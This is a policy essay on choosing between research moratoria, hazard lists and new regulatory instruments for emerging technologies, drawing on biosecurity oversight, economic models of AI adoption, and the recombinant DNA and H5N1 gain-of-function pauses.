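# Moratoria, hazard lists and new regulatory instruments: how to choose between them for emerging technologies

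## Pauses, lists and new instruments: what each one is

Legislatures, agencies, research funders and professional societies all take part in technology governance, which means steering how people develop and use a technology. When a technology is new and may be dangerous, they mostly either suspend the work for a time (a moratorium, or pause) or publish a list of dangerous items and attach special rules to them. A third option, slower and less common, is to design a new tool, such as a duty on DNA manufacturers to check who is ordering what. All three are governing instruments, a term that covers legal duties, technical devices such as screening software, and organisational arrangements such as review boards.

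The choice between moratoria, hazard lists and new regulatory instruments is unsettled in biology, where laboratories can alter viruses and buy made-to-order DNA, and in artificial intelligence, where governments and companies are debating pauses.

### Pauses

*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) reviews twelve historical moratoria, on matters from whaling to human cloning, and defines a moratorium as "a temporary or provisional prohibition of some specified activity". Anyone who declares one has to settle what it covers, who adopts it, who must obey it and how it ends. It can end on a set date, after an event such as a measured rise in temperature, or through a decision procedure such as a majority vote at an annual meeting. Afterwards the activity may resume, with or without limits, or be prohibited permanently.

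An everyday example is the moratorium that some American cities and counties have placed on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and cloud services. On 9 November 2026 the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its moratorium. The city will accept no rezoning or building-permit applications for data centres until 30 June 2027, so that officials have time to assess possible regulations (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). The moratorium covers a clearly defined set of applications in one city and has a fixed end date. Loudoun County, Virginia, the country's data-centre capital, followed with a 12-month halt on approvals (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states already had at least one city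 or county that had moved to pause construction.

A pause is attractive because a council can adopt one in a single evening, knowing very little about what it is pausing. But Edmond's vote extended an existing pause before the council had permanent rules. An end date brings a pause to a proper close only if somebody does the intended work in the meantime.

A ban, unlike a moratorium, is permanent. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, a guide to proposals for restricting solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth), also distinguishes them by purpose. People ban what they consider morally impermissible or unacceptably risky, and use a moratorium to learn more or to calm a dispute long enough to reach an agreement. The usual example of a successful moratorium is the one on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different species. Researchers halted certain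 experiments in 1974, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, judged the risks manageable and lifted the halt under strict guidelines.

A moratorium and a ban can be hard to tell apart in practice. A moratorium amounts to a ban if the conditions for lifting it are impossible to meet, or so vague that nobody could show they had met them. SRM360 gives the alteration of inheritable human DNA as a case where this happened. According to an analysis in Just Security, negotiated international moratoria are also difficult to unwind, even when carefully drafted, because people later describe them as stricter than they are. Its example is a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a non-binding invitation to consider limits on geoengineering, which some groups have since treated as a moratorium in force. A moratorium may also restrain only the states and scientists who were already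 inclined to behave responsibly, according to the same analysis. These last two problems matter less for a city council, which controls the permits and can repeal its own vote.

### Lists, and the difference between hazard and risk

A hazard list names particular things and attaches rules to them. A familiar example is the list of items, such as knives and fireworks, that airport security staff keep out of the cabin. Travellers can check their bags against the list at home, and officers don't have to judge travellers' intentions. But the regulator has to know the dangerous items in advance and name them precisely enough that two officers would agree on what counts. The list also misses any weapon that nobody has thought of, so the regulator has to update it when something new turns up.

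A hazard list records hazard, which is only part of risk. *Hazard vs. Risk*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), illustrates the distinction with an example in which a shark in the sea is a hazard and swimming with it is a risk. EFSA's *hazard* glossary entry explains that a hazard is a capacity to harm, while risk is the likelihood that the harm occurs under given conditions, such as how much of a contaminant is in the food and how often people eat it. *Hazard versus risk*, from the University of Veterinary Medicine Budapest, repeats a fuller definition from the food-safety field that also counts the severity of the effect. Severity matters a good deal for rare disasters, because a very unlikely laboratory accident can still be a large risk if it could start a pandemic.

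A list can therefore burden a careful laboratory doing harmless work with a listed microbe, and it can miss a dangerous experiment on an unlisted one. One alternative is a function-based rule, which covers things based on what they do or could do, whatever they are called. "No weapons in the cabin" is one example. It covers items that nobody foresaw, but the officer has to decide what counts as a weapon.

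### New instruments

The roadside breath test is a regulatory instrument that had to be invented. Engineers built a device that estimates alcohol in the blood, legislators set a limit, police forces trained officers to use the device, and courts came to accept its readings. None of these steps would have done much alone. A government that wants a new instrument needs time, people who can design it, and a way to test whether it works before everybody depends on it.

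Governments seem to underestimate the time required more than any other demand. In a 2026 brief, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington policy organisation, complains that the United States took thirteen years to update its guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA. FAS believes that a dedicated agency would have rolled out screening in 18 months, but it offers no worked comparison for that figure, which is better read as an ambition than as an estimate.

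In practice, the three tools are often used together. A pause can give engineers and lawyers months to build an instrument. Screening software, one such instrument, can check each DNA order against a list of dangerous sequences. A pause on "dangerous" experiments needs either a list or a function-based rule to define which experiments it covers. Officials therefore rarely pick one tool and discard the others, and the harder decision is usually which to rely on while the others are unavailable.

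### Why early regulators know so little

The background difficulty is usually called "the pacing problem". Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a problem in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Legislation, agency rule-making and court review each take years, and a technology can change substantially in that time.

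In *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Thierer (2022) adds that regulators seldom revise their rules. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated once. The figures suggest that revision is rare unless someone has the job of doing it. They do not measure how much technology law is obsolete, because they cover regulations of every sort and an old rule about a stable subject may still be good.

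Regulators face a problem of knowledge as well as speed. The classic statement of it is David Collingridge's "dilemma of control", which Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes at length. Early in a technology's life, people can change its course easily but cannot foresee its social consequences. By the time the bad consequences are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and changing it is expensive and slow. An early regulator has no accident record to study and few users to observe, and the people who understand the technology best are often its developers.

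Technology Liberation Front treats the dilemma as mostly a restatement of the pacing problem, but the two are better kept separate because they need different remedies. When a technology develops faster than the rules for it, a government can slow it with a pause or find ways to write rules faster. A pause is less certain to help when the problem is that too little is known about the technology, because it then helps only if it allows the research needed to learn more. A list helps with neither problem until someone has identified the hazards.

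Bennett Moses, a law scholar at the University of New South Wales, argues that drafting techniques such as writing rules in general terms may handle existing technologies properly and still fail as technology changes. She looks instead to the wider set of institutions that keep law working. Her argument applies to function-based rules, which age better than lists but still need somebody to interpret them when an unusual case arises.

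### How the United States oversees risky biology

American oversight of biological research aims to provide both biosafety (protection against accidental exposure and release) and biosecurity (protection against theft and deliberate misuse). No single law covers both. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance, much of it written by officials in response to particular events.

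The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the health and agriculture departments, regulates a list of microbes and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. Laboratories that hold them must register, staff undergo federal background checks, and violations carry legal penalties. According to the Congressional Research Service, no other federal law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity has such far-reaching, enforceable penalties, but this one covers only the agents on the list.

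The second lever is funding. An agency can write safety rules into the terms of a grant, and a university that wants the grant must follow them. These conditions can extend beyond the funded project. GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that if the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, pays for any of an institution's work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, the institution must apply the NIH's guidelines to all of its work of that kind, including privately funded projects. The country's main laboratory safety manual, by contrast, is advisory, although many institutions base their own policies on it.

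In July the United States Government (2026) changed the most contested of the funding conditions with a *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It forbids federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or infecting new hosts, and that could have serious consequences for society. Research that might meet this definition can get federal money only after an independent board has reviewed it. An institution that breaks the terms can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy describes this as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, and its definition is indeed function-based. But the list-based select agent rules stay in force, and the policy also orders officials to publish a new list of foreign "entities of concern".

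Export controls, the third layer, restrict what companies and researchers may send abroad but don't address dangers that stay within the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers many of these controls.

The three layers leave a gap. If a company takes no federal money, works on a virus that is not on the select agent list, and ships nothing overseas, none of them would clearly stop it from attempting an experiment that the July policy would bar a university from doing with a federal grant. A footnote in the policy says that stopping such research everywhere would take further legislation.

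### The claim in dispute

The FAS brief calls this pattern the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because he can see better there. Each agency notices the dangers that its own tool can handle, and a researcher whose microbe is not on the list concludes that security is someone else's concern. The brief draws the claim at issue from this diagnosis and makes it one of seven requirements for reform. It argues that because moratoria are "a heavy hammer" and hazard lists suit dangers whose seriousness is already known, some institution must have the authority and capacity to design new instruments when the old ones fail. The brief calls this a development mandate, as distinct from a coordination mandate, which lets an official align what existing agencies do with the tools they have.

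The idea has political backing. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology* rejected agency-by-agency improvement in favour of a "consolidated, dedicated" capability. In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would take a first step (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*). The bill would have the White House find the gaps and plan how to close them, but would not itself create the new body.

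Plenty of informed people disagree, for different reasons. Thierer thinks legislatures and agencies are already overwhelmed, and prefers soft law, meaning industry standards, codes of conduct and other arrangements without full legal force. Marchant, in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, also favours soft law for AI, but with less enthusiasm, calling it possibly the worst form of governance except for all the others. One respondent in *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, a set of replies in Issues in Science and Technology to a proposal for a national biosafety agency, warns that the politicisation of biosecurity could undermine any new framework before it is established. The American Society for Microbiology objects on more practical grounds. Its strategy chief told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of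 foreign collaboration* (2026), that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful research.

The claim also has weaknesses. The effect of a pause depends on its scope, and several of the geoengineering proposals that SRM360 describes would stop deployment but allow small experiments, which might help research by reassuring the public. And the July policy orders existing agencies to set up a new review board within 90 days, with no development mandate behind it. This is weak evidence against the FAS position, because ordering a board is much easier than making one work, but it does show that the present system can at least start building new instruments. Better evidence has to come from cases in which a government's research pause, hazard list or new instrument lasted long enough to leave a record.

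## Describing the hazard before choosing a tool

The FAS brief recommends identifying the concern first, independently of what any agency can already do about it, and only then choosing or building an instrument. This order is meant to counter the streetlight effect, the habit of noticing only the dangers that existing tools can handle.

### The streetlight effect in four programmes

The Federation of American Scientists finds the effect in four parts of American biosecurity. Three are the NIH's funding conditions, the select agent list and export controls. Together they miss work on unlisted microbes that takes no federal money and stays in the country. According to the brief, the share of research done without federal money is growing. The fourth is American implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention. It focuses on states and on the intention to make weapons, so it doesn't cover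 a civilian laboratory that creates something dangerous during ordinary research.

These examples are better evidence that agencies lack legal powers than that they are unaware of hazards. An agency can know about a hazard and have no authority to act on it. The July 2026 policy, for example, notes that stopping dangerous research everywhere would take legislation. A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend: agencies spend their people and money on hazards they can act on, and so learn little about the others. Sam Weiss Evans, the contact for the FAS brief, made this argument in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). Oversight puts substantial resources into research that officials already suspect and has barely any left for the rest, so new concerns are most likely to arise in research that nobody is monitoring.

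His example is a group at an American pharmaceutical company who used AI to predict whether candidate drugs would be toxic. For a talk at a security conference, they changed the software to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it produced 40,000 that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX and many new molecules predicted to be more potent than known chemical weapons. The molecules existed only on a computer, and making them would have been a separate problem. The researchers had never thought about misuse, even though they had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola.

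One way to catch the streetlight effect early is to look at how officials have worded the problem. In *A Framework for Governing Emerging Technologies*, written for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, Reddy and Naik (2025) advise that a policy objective should contain no ready-made solution. They suggest checking that at least three mutually exclusive solutions could meet it. "Add this virus to the list" fails this test because it names a single solution. "Make an escape of this virus less likely over the next five years" passes, since a government could stop the work, require better containment, or move the research to a harmless relative of the virus.

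### Six questions

A 2012 book edited by the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker offers a precedent for this kind of checklist. It graded emerging biological and chemical technologies as high, medium or low on two sets of criteria, which are listed in Michael Moodie's review for the Arms Control Association, *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. The risk of misuse depended on how accessible the technology was, how easily someone could misuse it, how much harm would follow and how soon. Governability depended on the technology's maturity, the number of disciplines it drew on, whether it consisted mostly of hardware or of information, how fast it was advancing and how far it had spread internationally. Only one of the technologies, miniature devices for making chemicals, scored high on both risk and governability.

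Moodie admired the case studies but doubted that another panel of equally good experts would have given the same grades. He also found almost no guidance on which measures to choose after grading. The six questions below overlap with Tucker's criteria, but each is included because its answer changes the choice of tool.

Regulators can list dangerous items only if someone can name them in advance. They can list VX because it has a name and a formula. The new molecules from the toxicity software had neither until the search ended, so for hazards like these regulators have to rely mainly on a function-based rule. Evans, who is critical of lists, still calls them "essential" for the known cases.

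*Is the harm reversible?* This depends on whether people can stop using the technology and whether anyone can undo the damage it has already done. Gans (2024) notes in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that the chemist Thomas Midgley invented both freon and leaded anti-knock petrol. Governments later forced a switch to substitutes, so the technologies were reversible, but the switch did nothing for people whom the lead had already harmed. Petrol cars have been harder to replace, even decades after their pollution became common knowledge. The escape of a contagious pathogen from a laboratory may be irreversible in both senses.

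*How fast is the field changing?* In a slow field, a detailed rule can stand for years. In a fast one, officials need to plan revisions when they write the rule (adaptive regulation), and a long pause may still be in force after its definition of the work it covers is out of date. Reddy and Naik also consider maturity, warning that strict rules at the discovery stage can stifle innovation. They prefer safeguards that tighten as a product nears the public. That is sensible for most products, but less so for pathogen research, where the first successful experiment may itself be dangerous.

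*How many actors could do the work?* Five laboratories can easily agree on a pause, but with five thousand, a government does better to control something they all have to buy, such as made-to-order DNA. The count should cover people with the skill to do harm as well as access to the materials. Turning the insecticide Amiton into a military nerve agent, for example, took an active network of people in government and industry, according to a study in Tucker's book. The count should also be international because, as Moodie points out, anyone planning misuse will prefer a country without controls.

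*Would the halted work itself supply the missing knowledge?* Sometimes researchers can study a danger by other means, such as computer models, harmless strains or records of past accidents. A pause then does little harm beyond delay. If only the suspect work can reveal the danger, nobody will learn more about it during a complete halt, so the pause needs an exemption for some closely supervised experiments.

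*Can an outsider observe compliance?* In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe find that the monitoring an arms control agreement needs depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and they also consider how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy. An essay in War on the Rocks applies this to biology, where a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the building around it may be full of commercial secrets. This is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, though political disputes also contributed to the failure of negotiations over one. The essay places the large computing clusters behind frontier AI somewhere between easy and hard to monitor, since thousands of advanced chips are at least physical objects.

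| Question | Answer and tool | Opposite answer and tool |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone name the dangerous items in advance? | Yes: a hazard list | No: a function-based rule, with reviewers to interpret it |
| Is the harm reversible? | Yes: go ahead, monitor, and make developers pay for damage | No: a pause or a cap before the dangerous step |
| How fast is the field changing? | Slowly: a detailed, lasting rule | Quickly: a short pause, or a rule with revisions already scheduled |
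| How many actors could do the work? | Few: a pause by agreement or order | Many: a duty on shared suppliers |
| Would the halted work supply the missing knowledge? | No: a full pause, with money for other studies | Yes: a narrow pause with exemptions, or a small supervised trial |
| Can an outsider observe compliance? | Yes: a binding pause or cap | No: build a means of checking, and use funding conditions meanwhile |

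These are rules of thumb, and nobody has tested them against outcomes. They will also conflict. For example, a virus experiment may threaten irreversible harm, which favours a pause, but also be the only way to gain the knowledge needed to end the pause. When the rules conflict, reversibility probably deserves the most weight, because it determines whether a government can undo a mistake. Observability comes next, since a government can't rely on a pause that nobody can check.

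### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Economists have studied whether society can gain the missing knowledge while work is halted, because the answer determines what a delay can achieve. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, whether or not anybody uses it. The best course in their model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

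Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harm is discovered only through use. His model has two periods. Using the technology brings a benefit *b* and, if it turns out to be harmful, a larger damage *d*. The regulator initially believes the technology is harmful with probability *μ*, and wider use in the first period makes a warning more likely. If the regulator can withdraw the technology after a warning, full use from the start is worth *b − μd* in the first period plus *δ(1 − μ)b* in the second, where *δ* is the weight given to the future.

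As an illustration, let *b* be 1, *d* be 3 and *δ* be 0.9. A regulator who could learn nothing would allow the technology only if *μ* were below one third, while one who could learn from its use and then withdraw it would allow it if *μ* were below about 0.49. Between those values, the expected loss in the first period is worth accepting for the information.

This argument is weaker when adoption can't be reversed. In that case, an optimistic regulator should slow adoption, although a pessimistic one might still allow a little use in order to learn. If a laboratory can find the harm, early use isn't needed for learning about it. Gans thinks laboratory learning works where laboratory conditions match those outside, as with drugs or building materials, and works less well where the harm depends on how people react to the technology.

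### Technology speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), models both kinds of learning together. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody is sure which. Evidence arrives both as the firm scales up and as time passes. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about harm to others or stands to take an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome.

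That policy is an adaptive speed limit, a hard cap on how far the technology may have advanced by each date. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in, and the firm pays nothing as long as it stays below the cap. A pause is the special case in which the cap stays fixed for a while.

The first theorem is that no other policy in the model, taxes included, offers a better worst case. The regulator sets the cap at the path it would follow if it ran the technology itself using only its own information. If the firm reaches the cap, society gets that path. If the firm holds back, it has bad news or wants to wait for more information. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so any reason for the firm to hold back is an even stronger reason for society to do so, and society ends up no worse off.

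The second theorem shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the same guarantee and that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. It therefore doesn't rely on a promise that the next government might break. Both results still hold if waiting also gives time to make a bad technology safe, which brings the model closer to the case for building new instruments.

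The assumptions suit some technologies much better than others. A speed limit needs a quantity to limit. The computation used to train an AI model might roughly serve, but virology has no equivalent quantity, and one experiment can create the whole hazard. The assumption that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator fails when an intelligence service knows who wants a weapon, or when researchers have never considered misuse. If the developer is more cautious than society, as a vaccine maker afraid of lawsuits might be, people can die because of its hesitation. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume a single firm with no rivals, an assumption that models of AI races drop. They leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

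### Liability after the fact

A government could also let the work proceed and make developers pay for any harm. Gans compares this with three restrictions imposed beforehand in his paper on the direction of innovation. He considers two competing technologies, one known to be harmful and another that may be. The current version of the harmful technology does more harm than good, but a version one step better would do more good than harm.

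A ban on research is the worst option, because people keep using the current harmful version and nobody improves it. A ban on adoption is better because it ends that use. A tax equal to the harm is at least as good as a ban on adoption, since it also stops people using the current version but lets them adopt an improved one if the benefits cover the damage. Liability is at least as good as the tax, because the tax applies only to the technology with proven harm, while the threat of a lawsuit also makes users of the technology without proven harm consider what it might do.

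Gans says that the ranking depends on the size of the harm. If the damage exceeds the benefits of even the best version, the case for prohibition is stronger. Liability also works less well when the harm is more than the developer could pay for, and there is again an argument for precaution if a laboratory can discover the harm before anyone is exposed. An engineered virus could meet all of these conditions, and a court would also have the problem of tracing an outbreak to one laboratory.

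Liability can also fail when developers and society disagree about the risk. In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), liability works perfectly when both hold the same beliefs, but fails when developers are more optimistic, because they expect to pay little. The regulator could correct for this optimism with an adjusted tax, but it would need to know what developers really believe, and they would have a reason to feign pessimism. When the risk is uncertain, Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator require a trial on a limited number of users, and then approve the product or withdraw it. This is a good approach for a product that the regulator can withdraw, so the choice again depends on reversibility.

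### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers and ignores discounting. Suppose a line of research yields benefits of 10 a year for ten years and carries a 10% chance of an irreversible loss of 500. The benefits total 100 and the expected loss is 50, so going ahead has an expected net value of 50.

Now suppose the government pauses the work for one year and pays for a study. If the hazard is real, the study detects it with probability *q*, and the government stops the research for good. The study raises no false alarms. There are three possible outcomes:

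- There is no hazard (90%). The research resumes and yields 90 over nine years, which adds 0.9 × 90 = 81 to the expected value.
- The hazard is real and the study finds it (10% × *q*). The research ends, and the value is 0.
- The hazard is real and the study misses it (10% × (1 − *q*)). The result is 90 − 500 = −410, which adds −41(1 − *q*).

The total is 81 − 41(1 − *q*), or 40 + 41*q*. The pause beats going ahead only if 40 + 41*q* is more than 50, so *q* has to exceed about 0.24. If the study is worthless (*q* = 0), the pause is worth 40, and the government has lost a year of benefits.

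If the loss is ten times as large, going ahead is worth 100 − 500 = −400, and almost any pause looks better. But the government could also give up the research permanently, which is worth 0. Pausing and then resuming after a clean result is worth 81 − 491(1 − *q*), which beats giving up only if *q* exceeds about 0.84. When the work is this dangerous, a weak study can therefore be reason enough to pause, but a clean result from it doesn't justify resuming.

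In another case, the loss is again 500, but the government commissions a safeguard instead of a study. The safeguard takes a year to build, cuts the remaining risk by 80% and reduces the benefits of each later year by 5%, to 9.5. The government can pause the research during the year of construction or let it continue.

| Option | Benefits | Expected loss | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead with no safeguard | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10% × 500 = 50 | 50 |
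| Pause while building | 9 × 9.5 = 85.5 | 2% × 500 = 10 | 75.5 |
| Build without a pause, risk even over ten years | 10 + 85.5 = 95.5 | (1% + 1.8%) × 500 = 14 | 81.5 |
| Build without a pause, half the risk in the first year | 10 + 85.5 = 95.5 | (5% + 1%) × 500 = 30 | 65.5 |

In the last two rows, the first percentage is the risk in the unprotected year and the second is the risk that remains after the safeguard arrives. The pause row assumes that a pause postpones the risky experiments without cancelling any. Each of the three ways of getting the safeguard is worth more than going ahead without one. If the risk is evenly spread, building the safeguard without a pause is worth 81.5, slightly more than the 81 from pausing for a perfect study.

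Whether to add a pause depends on how much of the risk comes early. If *f* is the share that falls in the first year, building without a pause is worth 85.5 − 40*f*, which drops below 75.5 once *f* passes one quarter. The choice also depends on the source of the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models AI development and separates the danger of each advance, which a pause halts, from the danger of running existing systems, which continues during the pause. The example here includes only danger that a pause can halt, so it overstates the value of a pause when the hazardous technology is already in use.

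The same figures show how liability can fail when a laboratory cannot pay for the whole loss. If the laboratory keeps all the benefits but has assets of only 50, it can never pay more than 50 towards a loss of 500. With the risk evenly spread, the safeguard lowers its expected bill from 5 to 1.4, a saving of 3.6, but reduces its benefits by 4.5, so the laboratory would not install it. If it had to pay for the whole loss, the safeguard would lower its expected bill from 50 to 14, and the laboratory would install it. Compulsory insurance could restore that incentive if insurers would sell the cover, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies.

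## When to pause research and how to write the pause

People may call for a moratorium for different reasons. Some want time to study a danger, some think the activity is wrong and would prefer a ban, and some want to stop a rival from gaining an advantage while talks go on. Herzog and Parson sort their twelve historical cases by these purposes into risk-management, principled-conflict and bargaining moratoria, though five have mixed purposes. They studied only moratoria that took effect, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often proposed moratoria fail to take effect.

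### Three purposes

A risk-management moratorium suits an activity that may do serious harm, that nobody yet knows how to control, and that is growing too fast to study properly. Its supporters often include the people who do the work, some because they are worried about the harm, and others because they think the danger is exaggerated but expect outsiders to impose something worse if they do nothing. The pause succeeds if experts can assess the risk without doing the suspended work, if they develop controls in the meantime, and if the public trusts the result. The recombinant DNA pause of the 1970s is the clearest example of success.

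People seek a principled-conflict moratorium when they consider an activity wrong whatever its risks but lack the votes to ban it. Herzog and Parson argue that the people who do the work never support one, so a government or other outside authority has to impose it. The moratorium on commercial whaling is a mixed case with a strong element of principled conflict. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986, and promised to reconsider after a scientific report in 1990. Its scientists reported that some stocks could sustain hunting, but the anti-whaling majority kept the moratorium, and the chairman of the scientific committee resigned. Success is hard to define because the two sides want opposite outcomes. At best, such a moratorium calms the dispute or lasts until technology offers a way to avoid it, as when researchers found sources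 of stem cells other than embryos.

A bargaining moratorium helps parties who know what they want and expect to gain from a deal, but who fear that one of them will spoil it by acting first. In the 1990s the United States and Mexico had not yet divided a patch of the deep Gulf of Mexico that probably held oil. American companies could drill there but Mexico's state company could not, so Mexicans feared that the Americans would drain shared reservoirs from the American side. In 1997 the United States promised to lease nothing in the area until the two countries agreed. A treaty in 2000 drew the border and barred drilling within 1.4 nautical miles of it for ten years, a ban the two governments later extended. They signed a fuller agreement on sharing the oil in 2012, and American leasing near the border began in 2014. Such a pause works only if it covers the acts that tempt the parties, lasts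 long enough for them to reach a deal, and is fair enough that all of them comply.

Before drafting a pause, officials should find out which of these purposes their supporters have in mind. An exit condition (the event or finding that ends the pause) based on safety evidence will satisfy people who worry about safety. But if most supporters object on principle, the evidence may change nothing, as happened with whaling.

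### Recombinant DNA

In 1972 researchers published the first successful experiments in joining DNA from different sources, and some of their colleagues soon began to worry about what might escape from a laboratory. After a conference in June 1973, its organisers asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. In July 1974 the committee, a dozen eminent scientists, published a letter asking researchers throughout the world to defer two types of experiment until they had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The committee had no power to compel anyone, and some researchers thought the danger too small to justify a halt, but according to Herzog and Parson, all of them observed it.

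In the same letter, the committee called for an international meeting and asked the NIH to write safety guidelines. These requests started the work that would end the pause. The meeting took place at Asilomar seven months later and included lawyers, officials and journalists as well as scientists. Participants sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each category with safety measures. Laboratories already used many of these measures for highly infectious microbes. The participants then ended most of the moratorium, over strong objections from a minority. They kept it for experiments with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and for those using more than ten litres of culture.

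The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976. Its director had insisted on public hearings, despite scepticism from scientists, but the agency chose not to make the guidelines binding regulations because it wanted to move quickly and be able to change them. Every federal research agency adopted them, as did most private biotechnology firms, which wanted to look prudent while Congress considered stricter bills. Within months the NIH began revising the guidelines, as evidence mounted that the danger was smaller than first thought, and it later relaxed them. Herzog and Parson could find no hazardous incident from this kind of laboratory research, despite millions of experiments.

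This was an unusually easy case because researchers could improve containment without doing the suspended experiments, they had existing practices to adapt, and the general halt lasted only seven months. The rules also did little about deliberate misuse, which containment doesn't prevent. The good outcome doesn't prove that the pause was necessary, since going straight ahead would apparently have done no harm either. The pause is easier to defend as a precaution with little downside. Nobody in 1974 knew that the experiments were safe, and if they had been dangerous, the containment rules would have been in place.

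### Bird flu, 2012

In 2011 two research groups, in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, announced they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. Natural H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it killed about 60% of the people it infected, according to an estimate from that period in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). Regulators in both countries first tried to limit publication, but both papers eventually appeared.

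In January 2012, thirty-nine leading influenza researchers announced a voluntary sixty-day research halt. The first aim in their statement was "to provide time to explain the public health benefits of this work". They also wanted to describe their safety measures and let governments review their policies. In March they extended the halt indefinitely. Researchers and regulators held several meetings that year, including a two-day workshop at the NIH, and the World Health Organization worked on laboratory guidance.

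In early 2013 the researchers announced that they would resume work in countries that had approved guidelines. Most countries, including the United States, had not yet adopted specific rules, and the risk assessment that the NIH had called for was unfinished. At the only meeting with broader participation, a former president of the Royal Society judged that ending the moratorium was probably more dangerous than keeping it. A critic in *Nature* called the whole effort "an academic exercise of self-justification".

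Like the 1974 pause, this one was started voluntarily by scientists and led to meetings and guidelines. But the 1974 committee presented the size of the hazard as an open question, whereas the influenza researchers began with the conclusion that their work was beneficial and set out to explain it. Herzog and Parson think the researchers saw the problem mainly as unfounded public fear, and used the moratorium to educate people while keeping control themselves.

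When a second pause came in 2014, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, an influenza researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told NPR (2014) that new regulations had followed the first one and that he did not know what else anyone needed. He wrote that researchers would never satisfy people who demanded "zero risk". His complaint is partly fair, because nobody had said in 2012 how much safety would be enough.

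### The federal funding pause, 2014 to 2017

The second pause followed safety breaches at high-security federal laboratories, which had mishandled anthrax and bird flu (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). On 17 October 2014 the government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause the serious respiratory diseases SARS and MERS. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. HHS, the federal health department, explained in its questions and answers that the pause applied to any influenza virus, not only the deadliest strains.

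The drafters tried to spare useful work. Researchers could keep testing natural viruses unless the tests were likely to strengthen the viruses, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. The government asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

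Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* also reports that twenty-one projects stopped. According to a press round-up, Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said that ten of them, all on influenza or MERS, later received exemptions. The other eleven stayed on hold until the pause ended. Collins called them "probably obsolete" by then and expected any researcher who wanted to resume to reapply from the beginning. The temporary pause therefore ended about half of the projects in practice.

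Exempting almost half of the projects suggests that the original scope was too broad. In MERS research, for example, Discover explained that no small laboratory animal is suitable for studying the natural virus, so scientists have to adapt the virus to an animal before they can test drugs against it, and that adaptation is itself a gain of function.

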